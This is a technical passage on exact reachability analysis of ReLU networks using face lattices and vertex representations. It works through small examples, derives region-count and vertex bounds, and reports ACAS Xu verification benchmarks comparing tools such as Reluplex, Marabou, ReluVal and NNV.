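Lemma 2. Suppose H cuts a k-dimensional face F and a (k+1)-dimensional face G, creating the new faces F′ = F ∩ H and G′ = G ∩ H. If G contains F, then G′ contains F′.

Proof. Every point of F ∩ H lies in F, hence in G, and also in H, so it lies in G ∩ H.

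By Lemma 1, the program can move from a crossed edge to the larger faces containing it without testing each one. Lemma 2 lets it copy the containments between new faces from those between the old faces instead of computing them from coordinates.

The procedure also relies on two facts that the lemmas do not cover. First, each new face has exactly one dimension fewer than the face it comes from whenever the old face has both a positive and a negative vertex, because H then passes through the old face's interior. Second, the climb reaches every face that H cuts. The vertices and edges of a face form a connected graph, so a path of edges links its positive vertices to its negative ones. If no vertex is exactly zero, the sign must change along some edge of that path, and the program climbs from that edge to the face.

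In the example from both papers, a plane H separates corner 1 of a tetrahedron, which is positive, from corners 2, 3 and 4, which are negative. H therefore crosses edges 12, 13 and 14, creating new vertices a, b and c respectively. Edges 12 and 13 lie in the triangle 123, edges 12 and 14 in 124, and edges 13 and 14 in 134. All three triangles lie in the solid 1234. The climb never reaches the triangle 234 because H crosses none of its edges.

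| Face that H cuts | New face | Piece on the positive side | Piece on the negative side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | a | 1a | 2a |
| 13 | b | 1b | 3b |
| 14 | c | 1c | 4c |
| 123 | ab | 1ab | 23ba |
| 124 | ac | 1ac | 24ca |
| 134 | bc | 1bc | 34cb |
| 1234 | abc | 1abc | 234abc |

The new faces contain one another in the same way as the old faces they come from. For instance, triangle 123 contains edges 12 and 13, so the new edge ab contains the new vertices a and b. The seven new faces form the lattice of triangle abc, which is a copy of the part of the old lattice covered in the climb.

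The program must still divide the old lattice. For the positive part, it collects every face that contains at least one positive vertex, which here means the eight faces that contain corner 1. For the negative part, it collects every face that contains corner 2, 3 or 4, which gives 14 faces, all except corner 1 itself. A face that H cuts appears in both collections, once for each of its pieces. The program then attaches the new faces to both parts, placing each one directly below the pieces of the face that H cut to create it.

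The positive part is a smaller tetrahedron with 8 + 7 = 15 non-empty faces. The negative part has the structure of a triangular prism, with the triangles 234 and abc at its ends. Its 14 + 7 = 21 non-empty faces are six vertices, nine edges, five facets and the solid itself.

The lattice makes the split simple but requires many updates. Suppose H cuts a five-dimensional box, such as the input set of an ACAS Xu property, parallel to one pair of its facets. H then cuts 81 of the box's 243 non-empty faces, and the program has to create a new face for each. Only 16 of the new faces are vertices. In 2021, the same group replaced the lattice with the smaller facet-vertex incidence matrix.

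### From one neuron to the whole network

After a split, the program applies the ReLU as the 2019 polytope method did. It sets the neuron's coordinate to zero at every vertex of the inactive part. This multiplies each vertex by an identity matrix with one diagonal entry replaced by zero, which changes the coordinates but not the lattice. The two parts still meet along the cut because the neuron's coordinate was already zero there.

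Within a layer, the program computes all incoming values first and then goes through the neurons one by one. Let Tᵢ stand for the sign test, any split and any zeroing at neuron i, applied to every polytope in a list. For an input polytope S, a layer with n neurons returns the list

Tₙ(… T₂(T₁({WS + b})) …).

The order in which the neurons are processed doesn't affect the final pieces, because setting the coordinate of neuron i to zero doesn't change the incoming value of neuron j.

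An outer loop passes the list from layer to layer. Each polytope on it enters the next layer with its own vertices and lattice.

The 2021 restatement uses recursion to avoid some of the tests. For each polytope, the program first finds all mixed neurons, whose coordinates are positive at some vertices and negative at others, and sets to zero the coordinates of neurons that are inactive throughout the polytope. It then splits the polytope at one of the mixed neurons and checks only the remaining mixed neurons in each part, as the star-set tool nnenum does.

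### An example with two neurons

Take the square with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and a hidden layer with two neurons whose incoming values are

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − 0.5.

The network's output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). At the corners, the incoming values are:

| Corner | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −1.5 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.5 |

Neuron 1 is positive at the two right-hand corners and negative at the two left-hand ones, so its boundary crosses the bottom and top sides. On the bottom side, z₁ falls from 1 at (1, −1) to −3 at (−1, −1), so t = 1/4 and the new vertex is (0.5, −1). On the top side, z₁ falls from 3 to −1, so t = 3/4 and the new vertex is (−0.5, 1). The only higher-dimensional face left to split is the square itself, which adds an edge between the two new vertices.

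The active part has the vertices (0.5, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−0.5, 1). The inactive part has (−1, −1), (0.5, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (−1, 1). Setting z₁ to zero puts the inactive part's vertices at (z₁, z₂) = (0, −1.5), (0, −1.5), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). These all lie on a line segment, but the program still records a quadrilateral.

The program splits on neuron 2 next, whose boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 0.5. The new vertices from the first split have z₂ = −1.5 at (0.5, −1) and z₂ = 0.5 at (−0.5, 1), so both parts have positive and negative vertices. In the active part, the boundary crosses the right side of the square and the slanted edge from the first split. The value of z₂ falls from 0.5 to −1.5 along both edges, so t = 1/4, and the new vertices are (1, 0.5) and (−0.25, 0.5). Without an updated record of the edges, the program would have missed (−0.25, 0.5).

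In the flattened part, the boundary again crosses the slanted edge at (−0.25, 0.5), and it crosses the left side of the square at (−1, 0.5). These two inputs have the same layer coordinates, (0, 0). If the program had simplified the flattened part to a segment, it would have found only one crossing point. The outputs would still be correct, but the program could no longer distinguish the two inputs.

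The two splits leave four regions. In the table, h₁ and h₂ are the two neurons' outputs, listed in the same order as the vertices.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Vertices of the region | (h₁, h₂) at the vertices | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | (−0.25, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (1, 1), (−0.5, 1) | (0, 0), (2.5, 0), (3, 0.5), (0, 0.5) | 0 to 3.5 |
| Active | Inactive | (0.5, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0.5), (−0.25, 0.5) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2.5, 0), (0, 0) | 0 to 2.5 |
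| Inactive | Active | (−1, 0.5), (−0.25, 0.5), (−0.5, 1), (−1, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, 0.5) | 0 to 0.5 |
| Inactive | Inactive | (−1, −1), (0.5, −1), (−0.25, 0.5), (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0) at all four | 0 only |

The last affine map adds h₁ and h₂ at each vertex. In the region where both neurons are active, this gives y = 0, 2.5, 3.5 and 0.5, so the region maps to [0, 3.5]. The other three regions map to intervals inside this one, so the reachable set is also [0, 3.5]. The network reaches its largest output at the corner (1, 1).

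### Vertices that lie exactly on a boundary

No vertex in the example has an incoming value of exactly zero, but adding one neuron can produce such a vertex. Suppose a second hidden layer has a neuron with incoming value y − 1, and consider the region where only neuron 1 is active. At its vertices (0.5, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0.5) and (−0.25, 0.5), the incoming values are −1, 0, 1.5 and −1, respectively. The value changes sign only along the edge from (1, 0.5) to (−0.25, 0.5), where interpolation gives a new vertex at (0.25, 0.5). The cut runs from this new vertex to the old vertex (1, −1), and both vertices belong to both parts.

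Yang and colleagues (2020) counted an edge as crossing H even if it only touches H at one end, but Yang and colleagues (2021) required one positive and one negative end. Either rule can fail if the program only climbs from the edges it selects.

The looser rule can select too many faces. Suppose corner 1 of a tetrahedron is positive, corner 2 is zero, and corners 3 and 4 are negative. Edges 23 and 24 touch H at corner 2, so the climb reaches triangle 234, where the rule would create a new edge. But H meets that triangle only at corner 2, so no such edge exists.

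The stricter rule can miss faces. If H cuts a square along its diagonal, two opposite corners have value zero, so no edge has one positive and one negative end. The program then has no edge to start climbing from.

A safer rule is to check the labels of all the vertices of each face. H cuts a face exactly when the face has both a positive and a negative vertex. The vertices of the new face are the new points on the cut face's edges, plus any of the cut face's original vertices labeled zero. A face whose vertices are all labeled zero lies within H and goes to both parts unchanged.

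How often this matters depends on the network. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) assumes that no existing vertex lies on a new boundary, which is true for almost every choice of weights. Some useful networks are exceptions. Yarbrough and colleagues train networks that must have a vertex at the origin, and their training method makes all first-layer boundaries pass through it. On two such networks, they found that Reachable Polyhedral Marching, an earlier tool for listing linear regions, gave wrong results. Networks without biases have the same problem. With two inputs, the first two boundaries usually create a vertex at the origin, and every later first-layer boundary passes through it.

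Rounding makes the labels even less clear-cut. At each vertex his program computed, Berzins checked the neurons whose incoming value should be exactly zero. In networks with four layers of ten neurons, the largest error was about seven orders of magnitude smaller than the width of the input set. A floating-point program therefore has to choose how close to zero a value must be to get the label "zero".

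### Running the algorithm in parallel

As in the 2019 polytope method, several processors can share the list of polytopes. Yang and colleagues describe two versions. One redivides the work at every layer. The other starts at a chosen layer j, and each process then takes its polytopes through all the remaining layers. They include the second version because passing polytopes between processes requires copying them in memory, and face lattices are large.

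If j is near the input, there may be too few polytopes to occupy every processor, and some of them will lead to far more pieces than others. But if j is late, the program does much of the work before the longer parallel stage begins.

A network with a single hidden layer has no later layer to start from, so Yang and colleagues first cut the input set into 1,024 parts. The result is still exact because the reachable set of the whole input set is the union of the reachable sets of its parts. However, the extra cuts don't follow activation boundaries, so they can divide one linear region into several pieces and make the list of output polytopes longer than necessary.

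Working on each polytope separately also repeats some calculations. In the example, the program computed the point (−0.25, 0.5) twice, once on each side of the slanted edge. Berzins points out that with D inputs, up to 2ᴰ⁻¹ regions can share an edge inside the input set, and each computes the same new vertex. With five inputs, the regions can compute the same point 16 times. His method avoids this repetition by storing each edge only once and splitting it for all the neighbouring regions together, but the regions are then no longer independent tasks.

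Yarbrough and colleagues keep the regions independent so that they can distribute the work more freely. Each region in one layer lies inside exactly one region of the previous layer, so the regions form a tree, and no two branches produce the same region. Their program passes each new region to an idle processor as soon as it finds it, without waiting for the rest of the layer or keeping a shared list of visited regions. On a 64-core processor, it listed the 39,835 linear regions of an ACAS Xu network in 8 seconds. That time is for a different algorithm from the face-lattice split, since the program finds regions by crossing facets and computes each region's vertices from scratch, but the same tree would suit both.

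## 2020: tracing unsafe outputs back to their inputs

After the last layer, the splitting algorithm has a list of output polytopes, some of which may overlap the unsafe set. To find the inputs responsible, the program needs the piece of the input set that produced each polytope and the affine map that takes one to the other. Yang and colleagues (2020) store both with every polytope from the first layer on.

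### The record kept with each polytope

The record consists of a subset R of the original input polytope, a matrix M and a vector d. Every input x in R produces the values

y = Mx + d

at the current stage of the network. At the start, R is the whole input polytope, M is the identity matrix and d is zero. The record then changes as follows:

- An affine layer with weights W and biases b computes W(Mx + d) + b, so M becomes WM and d becomes Wd + b. R stays the same.
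- A split replaces R with two smaller pieces, which both inherit M and d.
- If neuron i is inactive on R, the program sets row i of M and entry i of d to zero.

In the two-neuron example, the hidden layer gives M the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and d becomes (0, −0.5). Where neuron 1 is inactive, the first row of M becomes (0, 0). The output layer adds the two hidden outputs, so it sums the rows of M and sums the entries of d. Where both neurons are active, the result is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5.

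M has one row for each neuron in the current layer and one column for each network input. In a hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network it therefore has 50 rows but only five columns.

### Moving a boundary back to the input set

Both activation boundaries and the boundaries of unsafe sets have the form a·y + c = 0. For neuron i, the vector a has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and c is zero. For an unsafe set, the safety property supplies a and c. Substituting y = Mx + d gives

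(a·M)x + (a·d + c) = 0,

which is usually a hyperplane in the input space. It separates the inputs in R whose values lie on one side of the original boundary from those whose values lie on the other. This substitution is known as pulling the boundary back.

The calculation multiplies by M without inverting it, because the program only has to find which inputs in R satisfy a condition on y. M often has no inverse. It may not be square, and each row of zeros can lower its rank, the number of dimensions the map preserves. Many inputs may also produce the same y.

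Where neuron 1 is inactive in the example, M has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so its rank is 1. Every input on the segment from (−1, 0.5) to (−0.25, 0.5) gives the same hidden values, (0, 0). Pulling back the boundary of neuron 2 gives the line x₂ − 0.5 = 0, which contains the whole segment.

If a·M is zero, x disappears from the equation and only the constant a·d + c remains. All of R then lies on one side of the boundary, or on the boundary itself if the constant is zero. The vertex sign test needs no special rule for this case, because the value is the same at every vertex.

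Star sets use the same substitution, with the basis matrix V and centre c in place of M and d. A star describes a set of unsafe inputs by inequalities, while the vertex method gives the set's corners, which a program can plot or measure directly.

### Cutting out the unsafe inputs

Suppose the unsafe outputs are those with a·y + c ≤ 0. For each linear region, the program rewrites the left side in terms of the input, as (a·M)x + (a·d + c), and evaluates it at the vertices. If none of the values is positive, every input in the region is unsafe. If some are positive and others negative, the program splits the region as it would for a neuron and keeps the negative piece.

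In the two-neuron example, let the unsafe set be y ≥ 3, or 3 − y ≤ 0. Each region has its own version of the condition:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output y | Condition for y ≥ 3 | Unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.75 | A triangle |
| Active | Inactive | 2x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 | None |
| Inactive | Active | x₂ − 0.5 | x₂ ≥ 3.5 | None |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 ≥ 3 | None |

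A pulled-back condition applies only inside its own region. The condition in the second row holds at the corner (1, 1) of the square, but it does not apply there because that corner belongs to the first region.

The program therefore cuts only the first region. At the vertices (−0.25, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (−0.5, 1), the values of 3 − y are 3, 0.5, −0.5 and 2.5. The sign changes along the two edges that meet at (1, 1). On the right side of the square, the value falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so t = 1/2 and the new vertex is (1, 0.75). Along the top, it falls from 2.5 to −0.5, so t = 5/6 and the new vertex is (0.75, 1).

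The unsafe input region is the triangle with corners (1, 0.75), (1, 1) and (0.75, 1). Its area is 1/32 and the square's area is 4, so unsafe inputs make up 1/128 of the input set.

If the unsafe set were y ≥ 3.5, the first region would only touch it, with the value zero at (1, 1) and positive values at its other vertices. A program that keeps only regions with a negative vertex would discard this region, although the input (1, 1) is a violation. When the unsafe set includes its boundary, the program has to keep the face formed by the zero vertices, even though that face has no volume.

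### Intersections and unions

Most properties need more than one inequality. Yang and colleagues allow an unsafe set to be either a convex set, given by several linear inequalities that must all hold, or a union of such sets.

For an intersection, the program cuts the region with the first half-space, passes the unsafe piece to the second, and continues until it has used them all. It can drop a piece as soon as one half-space excludes it. Property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks is an example. An output violates it if the clear-of-conflict score y₁ is the highest, which means that yⱼ − y₁ ≤ 0 for each of the other four scores. If Mⱼ is row j of M, the pulled-back conditions are

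(Mⱼ − M₁)x + (dⱼ − d₁) ≤ 0, for j = 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Checking only the output vertices can miss unsafe outputs. In the region where both neurons are active, the outputs at the vertices are 0, 2.5, 3.5 and 0.5. If the unsafe set were 1 ≤ y ≤ 2, all four vertices would be safe, but the region would still contain inputs with unsafe outputs. Cutting the region with y ≥ 1 and then with y ≤ 2 finds these inputs, which lie in the strip where x₁ + x₂ is between 0.75 and 1.25.

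Unions can cause the opposite mistake. If the unsafe outputs were those with y ≤ 0.5 or y ≥ 2.5, all four vertices would be unsafe, but the outputs between 0.5 and 2.5 would be safe. The program therefore has to process each set in the union separately and collect the resulting pieces.

These pieces can overlap. If a property requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score, the unsafe set is a union of four half-spaces, one for each other advisory that could score lower. An input for which two of those advisories score lower appears in two pieces. The overlap doesn't affect whether the property holds, but adding up the volumes of the pieces would count it more than once. To avoid this, the program can check the second half-space against only the parts of the region outside the first, the third against only the parts outside both, and so on.

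### Why the unsafe input region is exact

Let P be the input polytope, and let R₁, …, Rₘ be the linear regions, with records Mₖ and dₖ. For a convex unsafe set Ay + c ≤ 0, where A is a matrix and c is now a vector, the cuts produce the pieces

Eₖ = {x in Rₖ : A(Mₖx + dₖ) + c ≤ 0}.

In exact arithmetic, the union of these pieces contains every violating input in P and no other input.

The proof first shows that the recorded M and d are correct. At the beginning, Mx + d equals x, as it should. Each affine layer applies its own map to M and d. The program zeroes a neuron's row only where the neuron's incoming value is at most zero, and the ReLU also outputs zero there. By induction, Mₖx + dₖ is the network's true output for every x in Rₖ.

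Every x in Eₖ lies in Rₖ, which is part of P, and its true output y satisfies Ay + c ≤ 0. So the pieces contain only violating inputs.

Conversely, suppose x is a violating input in P. The regions cover P because each split keeps both parts, so x lies in some Rₖ. Its output y = Mₖx + dₖ satisfies Ay + c ≤ 0, so x lies in Eₖ. If the unsafe set is a union, the same argument applies to each set in the union.

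The argument still holds when different regions have outputs in common. If two regions can produce the same unsafe output, the program finds the responsible inputs in both.

Floating-point rounding can move the cuts slightly, which matters most when a violation is very small. Some other papers count 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate at least one of their properties, but Yang and colleagues count 35 and attribute the difference to rounding. A program can test a reported piece by running the network on a point inside it, such as the average of its vertices, but this can't reveal a piece that the program missed.

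### Storing paired vertices instead of a matrix

The group's 2021 method for convolutional networks (Yang et al., 2021) stores the vertices of each linear region and pairs each vertex with its image in the current layer, so the backward step does not need M and d. An affine layer changes the images but not the pairing. When a region is split, the method cuts both the input and output polytopes and pairs each new input vertex with a new output vertex.

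The program evaluates the unsafe conditions on the output vertices. Where a condition changes sign along an edge, the new vertex lies at the same fraction t along the edge in both input and output space. In the example, the edge between the inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, 1) has the outputs 2.5 and 3.5. The output 3 is halfway between them, so the corresponding input is the midpoint of the edge, (1, 0.75).

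The pairs contain the same information as M and d, because with D inputs, any D + 1 pairs determine the affine map, provided that their input points don't all lie on one hyperplane. Between (1, 0.5) ↦ 2.5 and (1, 1) ↦ 3.5, the output rises by 2 per unit of x₂. Between (−0.5, 1) ↦ 0.5 and (1, 1) ↦ 3.5, it rises by 2 per unit of x₁. So M = (2, 2) and d = 3.5 − 4 = −0.5.

The matrix can take less arithmetic, however. With five inputs, updating M and d between two 50-neuron layers takes 15,000 multiplications and evaluating the 50 neurons at 32 input vertices takes another 8,000, while moving the 32 output vertices takes 80,000. The matrix also takes less memory in the hidden layers, where M and d together have 300 entries and the 32 images have 1,600.

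Paired vertices make it simple to trace unsafe outputs back to their inputs, because every unsafe piece comes with its vertices in both the input and output spaces. Yang and colleagues later used these pairs to retrain unsafe networks.

### Counting and drawing the unsafe pieces

When the unsafe set is convex, as in property 2, each linear region contributes at most one unsafe piece. The share of regions that contain violations can differ from the share of the volume that does, because regions can vary greatly in size.

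The group's open-source tool, Shaddadi's *Veritex*, includes a demonstration on a network with three inputs, two outputs and eight layers of seven neurons. The program draws the input box in three dimensions and marks the exact part that leads to unsafe outputs.

### What the whole region offers

The whole region shows where the violations are and how far they extend, which a single counterexample, such as (1, 1) in the two-neuron example, cannot. Each input's exact range among the violations runs from its smallest to its largest value at the vertices. In the example, both inputs range from 0.75 to 1, so the network is safe whenever either input is below 0.75.

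ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so a two-dimensional plot has to leave out three. To draw a piece of the unsafe input set, a program can drop those three coordinates from every vertex and take the convex hull of the resulting points. Each point in the drawing is unsafe for at least one choice of the missing inputs, but it may be safe for others.

The volume of the region gives the probability of a violation if all inputs are equally likely. When the unsafe set is convex, the pieces overlap at most along their boundaries, so a program can split each piece into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and add up their volumes. In the example, the probability is 1/128, about 0.8%. A test with 100 random inputs would miss the triangle about 46% of the time.

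A program can also reuse the linear regions to check another property. Lowering the threshold in the example from y ≥ 3 to y ≥ 2 requires only new cuts at the output. The unsafe inputs now form two pieces:

- Where both neurons are active, they form a quadrilateral with corners (0.75, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0.25, 1).
- Where only neuron 1 is active, they form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5).

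The pieces share the edge from (0.75, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). Their union is not convex and fills 5/64 of the square, ten times as much as before.

Properties 1 and 2 of the ACAS Xu networks have the same input set, so a program can reuse the regions it computed for Property 1 to check Property 2. It could also reuse them for a smaller input set by cutting them down to that set, but a larger set would require new computation for the added inputs.

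Other exact methods can also work backwards from outputs to inputs, including *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022), which lists regions of the input space one after another. Reusing the sets in the face-lattice method takes extra memory, because new cuts require the edges of each region, so the program has to keep the face lattices as well as the vertices.

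## 2020: how many sets and vertices arise, and the first benchmark results

The running time of the face-lattice method depends mainly on how many polytopes the program processes and how much work each one takes. Activation boundaries determine the number of polytopes. The work per polytope depends on how many vertices and faces it has, and therefore largely on the number of network inputs.

### How many linear regions a network can have

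A network with m hidden neurons has at most 2ᵐ linear regions, which Yang and colleagues give as the worst case for their algorithm.

For a network with one hidden layer, geometry gives a far lower limit. The activation boundaries are m hyperplanes in a d-dimensional input space. Let r(m, d) be the largest number of regions they can form. The first m − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most r(m − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each of these pieces splits one region in two. So

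r(m, d) = r(m − 1, d) + r(m − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and it follows that

r(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit this bound to Zaslavsky's work of 1975. Hyperplanes in general position, such as randomly chosen ones, always form exactly this many regions, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) note in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. The sum equals 2ᵐ when m is at most d, and is close to mᵈ/d! when m is much larger than d.

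For 50 neurons and five inputs, the sum is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936,

while 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵.

The same bound applies to a deeper layer inside each region formed by the earlier layers. Serra and colleagues tighten it by replacing d with the dimension of the region's image, if that is smaller. For example, if only two neurons of the previous layer are active in a region, its image has at most two dimensions, so 50 neurons can divide it into at most 1,276 pieces. Without this refinement, the limit for an ACAS Xu network is 2,369,936 to the sixth power, with one factor for each hidden layer.

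Networks in practice have far fewer regions than that limit. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the expected number of regions per unit volume in a random network is at most (T × number of neurons)ᵈ/d!, where the constant T depends on the distribution of the weights and biases. Depth does not appear in the formula. They also argue, less formally, that the average number of regions over the whole input space is about the same as for a single-layer network with the same total number of neurons. A deep network can exceed this only if its neurons switch on and off many times across the input space, which requires very large or finely coordinated gradients.

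They tested this on networks learning to classify handwritten digits, counting the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The counts began near half the square of the number of neurons, dipped slightly during training and then recovered, but never grew exponentially.

The estimates for an ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons and five inputs, differ enormously:

| Estimate | Number of regions |
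|---|---|
| Every activation pattern (2³⁰⁰) | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| One-layer bound applied six times | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| Estimate for random networks (300⁵/5!) | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Found by the face-lattice method on property 1 | 39,810 to 1,295,596 |

The first three rows cover the whole input space, while the last covers only the input set of property 1. Even the largest count, for N₄,₆, is below the limit for a single 50-neuron layer.

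The two-input tests in the 2020 paper allow a more direct comparison with the one-layer formula. A network with 500 neurons could have up to 125,251 regions, but the program found 16,760 sets. With 1,000 neurons, the limit is 500,501 and the program found 192,709. Many pairs of boundaries probably cross outside the input set, and the program doesn't count the regions they create there.

A user can't expect to compute the number of regions efficiently beforehand. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so it is among the hardest counting problems. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number even within an exponential factor for networks with two or more hidden layers.

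### How many vertices each set has

The initial d-dimensional box has 2ᵈ vertices. The upper bound theorem, which Peter McMullen proved in 1970, limits how much this number can grow as cuts add facets. In five dimensions, a polytope with m facets has at most (m − 3)(m − 4) vertices, which is 42 for ten facets and 272 for twenty. A region of an ACAS Xu network has at most 310 facets, one for each of the 300 neurons and one for each of the 10 sides of the input box, so it has at most 93,942 vertices.

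The average is much lower. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Vertex Enumeration of Arrangement*, consider hyperplanes in general position, where every d of them meet at a point and no other hyperplane passes through it. With n hyperplanes, there are C(n, d) such points. Each is a vertex of 2ᵈ regions, because a region can lie on either side of each of the d hyperplanes. For 50 neurons and five inputs, the average number of vertices per region is therefore

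32 × 2,118,760 / 2,369,936 ≈ 28.6,

slightly less than the 32 vertices of a box.

A similar limit holds for deep networks. The theorem that regions have at most 2d facets on average doesn't itself limit the number of vertices, but Gaines and Bi also proved a version for faces of every dimension. For each k from 1 to d, the k-dimensional faces have at most 2k facets on average. Let Nₖ be the number of k-dimensional faces in the network's division of the input space, counting each shared face once. A face of dimension k − 1 lies on d − k + 1 activation boundaries. Moving off any one of these boundaries, to either side, leads into a k-dimensional face, so the smaller face is a facet of 2(d − k + 1) larger ones. The theorem therefore gives

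(d − k + 1)Nₖ₋₁ ≤ kNₖ.

Multiplying these inequalities for k = 1 to d cancels the factors and leaves N₀ ≤ N_d, so there are no more vertices than regions. Each vertex belongs to 2ᵈ regions, so the average region has at most 2ᵈ vertices, whatever the network's depth and width.

Like the facet theorem, this result excludes degenerate weights and averages over the whole input space, and some regions are much more complicated than the average. In Gaines and Bi's experiments, the most common number of facets was just below 2d, but the distribution had a long tail of regions with more. The sides of the input box can also raise the average.

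A cut parallel to one side of a five-dimensional box creates 16 new vertices, and the program stores each of them twice, once for each piece. A slanted cut can create more. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, the cut x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 2.5 crosses 30 edges and leaves 16 of the original vertices on each side. Each piece then has 46 vertices, so the program stores 92 instead of the original 32.

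The face lattice grows faster still, because a d-dimensional box has 3ᵈ non-empty faces. With ten inputs, that is 59,049 faces for 1,024 vertices.

### Why inputs matter more than width

The one-layer limit grows roughly like mᵈ, where m is the number of neurons and d is the number of inputs. With five inputs, doubling the width from 50 to 100 neurons raises the limit from 2.4 million to 79 million, a factor of about 33. With 50 neurons, doubling the inputs from five to ten raises it from 2.4 million to 13.4 billion, a factor of about 5,700. Doubling the inputs also multiplies the number of vertices in the input box by 32, whereas adding neurons leaves the box unchanged.

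Complexity theory results show a similar pattern. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) studied networks with one hidden layer and "two-level lattice" networks, which combine affine functions through minimums and maximums. They proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, verification time for either type grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Verification time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

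Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, bound the running time of verification for deeper networks. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the running time is at most n^(Ld) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, so it is polynomial if both d and L are fixed. Their algorithm divides the input space layer by layer, as the vertex methods do, but uses linear programs to find regions with nonzero volume and check their outputs.

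They also proved that no algorithm can do much better on all networks, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For any fixed depth, the exponent has to grow in proportion to d. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. Their proof packs many choices into the digits of one number, and successive hidden layers extract the digits one by one.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that if the number of inputs can grow instead, verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) constructs one-hidden-layer networks that stay hard to verify when small random errors affect every weight and bias. All these hardness results concern the worst case and don't predict the running time on a particular trained network.

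### The ACAS Xu tests

Yang and colleagues ran six tools on properties 1 to 4 for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 180 cases in total. They used a computer with a 3.4 GHz Intel Core i7-6700 processor and 64 GB of memory, and allowed five hours for each case.

Besides the face-lattice method, they tested Reluplex, Marabou, Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode, NNV with exact star sets, and ReluVal. ReluVal bounds the outputs with interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and upper limit for each quantity, and splits the input box when the bounds are too loose. Reluplex and ordinary Marabou ran without parallel processing, while the other four tools had eight processors.

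Each entry in the first table lists, in order, how many networks the tool found unsafe, found safe, and failed to finish.

| Tool | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 0 / 28 / 17 | 40 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 42 / 0 | 3 / 42 / 0 |
| Marabou | 0 / 38 / 7 | 39 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 42 / 0 | 3 / 42 / 0 |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 0 / 45 / 0 | 39 / 4 / 2 | 3 / 41 / 1 | 3 / 42 / 0 |
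| ReluVal | 0 / 45 / 0 | 39 / 6 / 0 | 3 / 42 / 0 | 3 / 42 / 0 |
| NNV, exact star sets | 0 / 14 / 31 | 10 / 4 / 31 | 3 / 42 / 0 | 3 / 42 / 0 |
| Face lattice | 0 / 45 / 0 | 39 / 6 / 0 | 3 / 42 / 0 | 3 / 42 / 0 |

The second table gives total times in seconds. The sign ">" marks totals that include or leave out unfinished cases.

| Tool | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
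| Reluplex | > 462,208 | > 153,292 | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | > 335,933 | > 160,024 | 19,466 | 8,470 |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 99,754 | > 89,294 | > 56,322 | 25,110 |
| ReluVal | 467 | 28,019 | 759 | 56 |
| NNV, exact star sets | > 711,271 | > 370 | 7,457 | 1,157 |
| Face lattice | 31,312 | 255 | 511 | 296 |

Only ReluVal and the face-lattice method finished every case. Reluplex wrongly reported an extra network, N₁,₇, as unsafe on property 2. Its supposed counterexample gave the scores −0.00, 0.30, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20. The first score, for clear of conflict, would have to be the highest to violate the property, and it is not.

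NNV is the closest comparison because it also computes the whole reachable set. On property 1, it finished 14 networks and found the same number of output sets as the face-lattice method, but took 42 to 58 times as long. On properties 3 and 4, which have smaller input sets, it took about 15 and 4 times as long. Since both tools produced the same number of sets, the face-lattice method must have spent less time per set. The tests don't separate the effect of using vertices from other differences between the two programs.

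The face-lattice method computed about 17 million output sets for property 1. It took between 1.7 and 2.3 milliseconds per set on every network, so the difference between 82 seconds for N₁,₁ and 2,348 seconds for N₄,₆ is almost entirely due to the number of sets.

ReluVal was 67 times faster than the face-lattice method on property 1. ReluVal can prove a large part of the input box safe with one interval calculation, while the face-lattice method has to visit every linear region before it checks any outputs.

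### How much of the property 2 result comes from reuse

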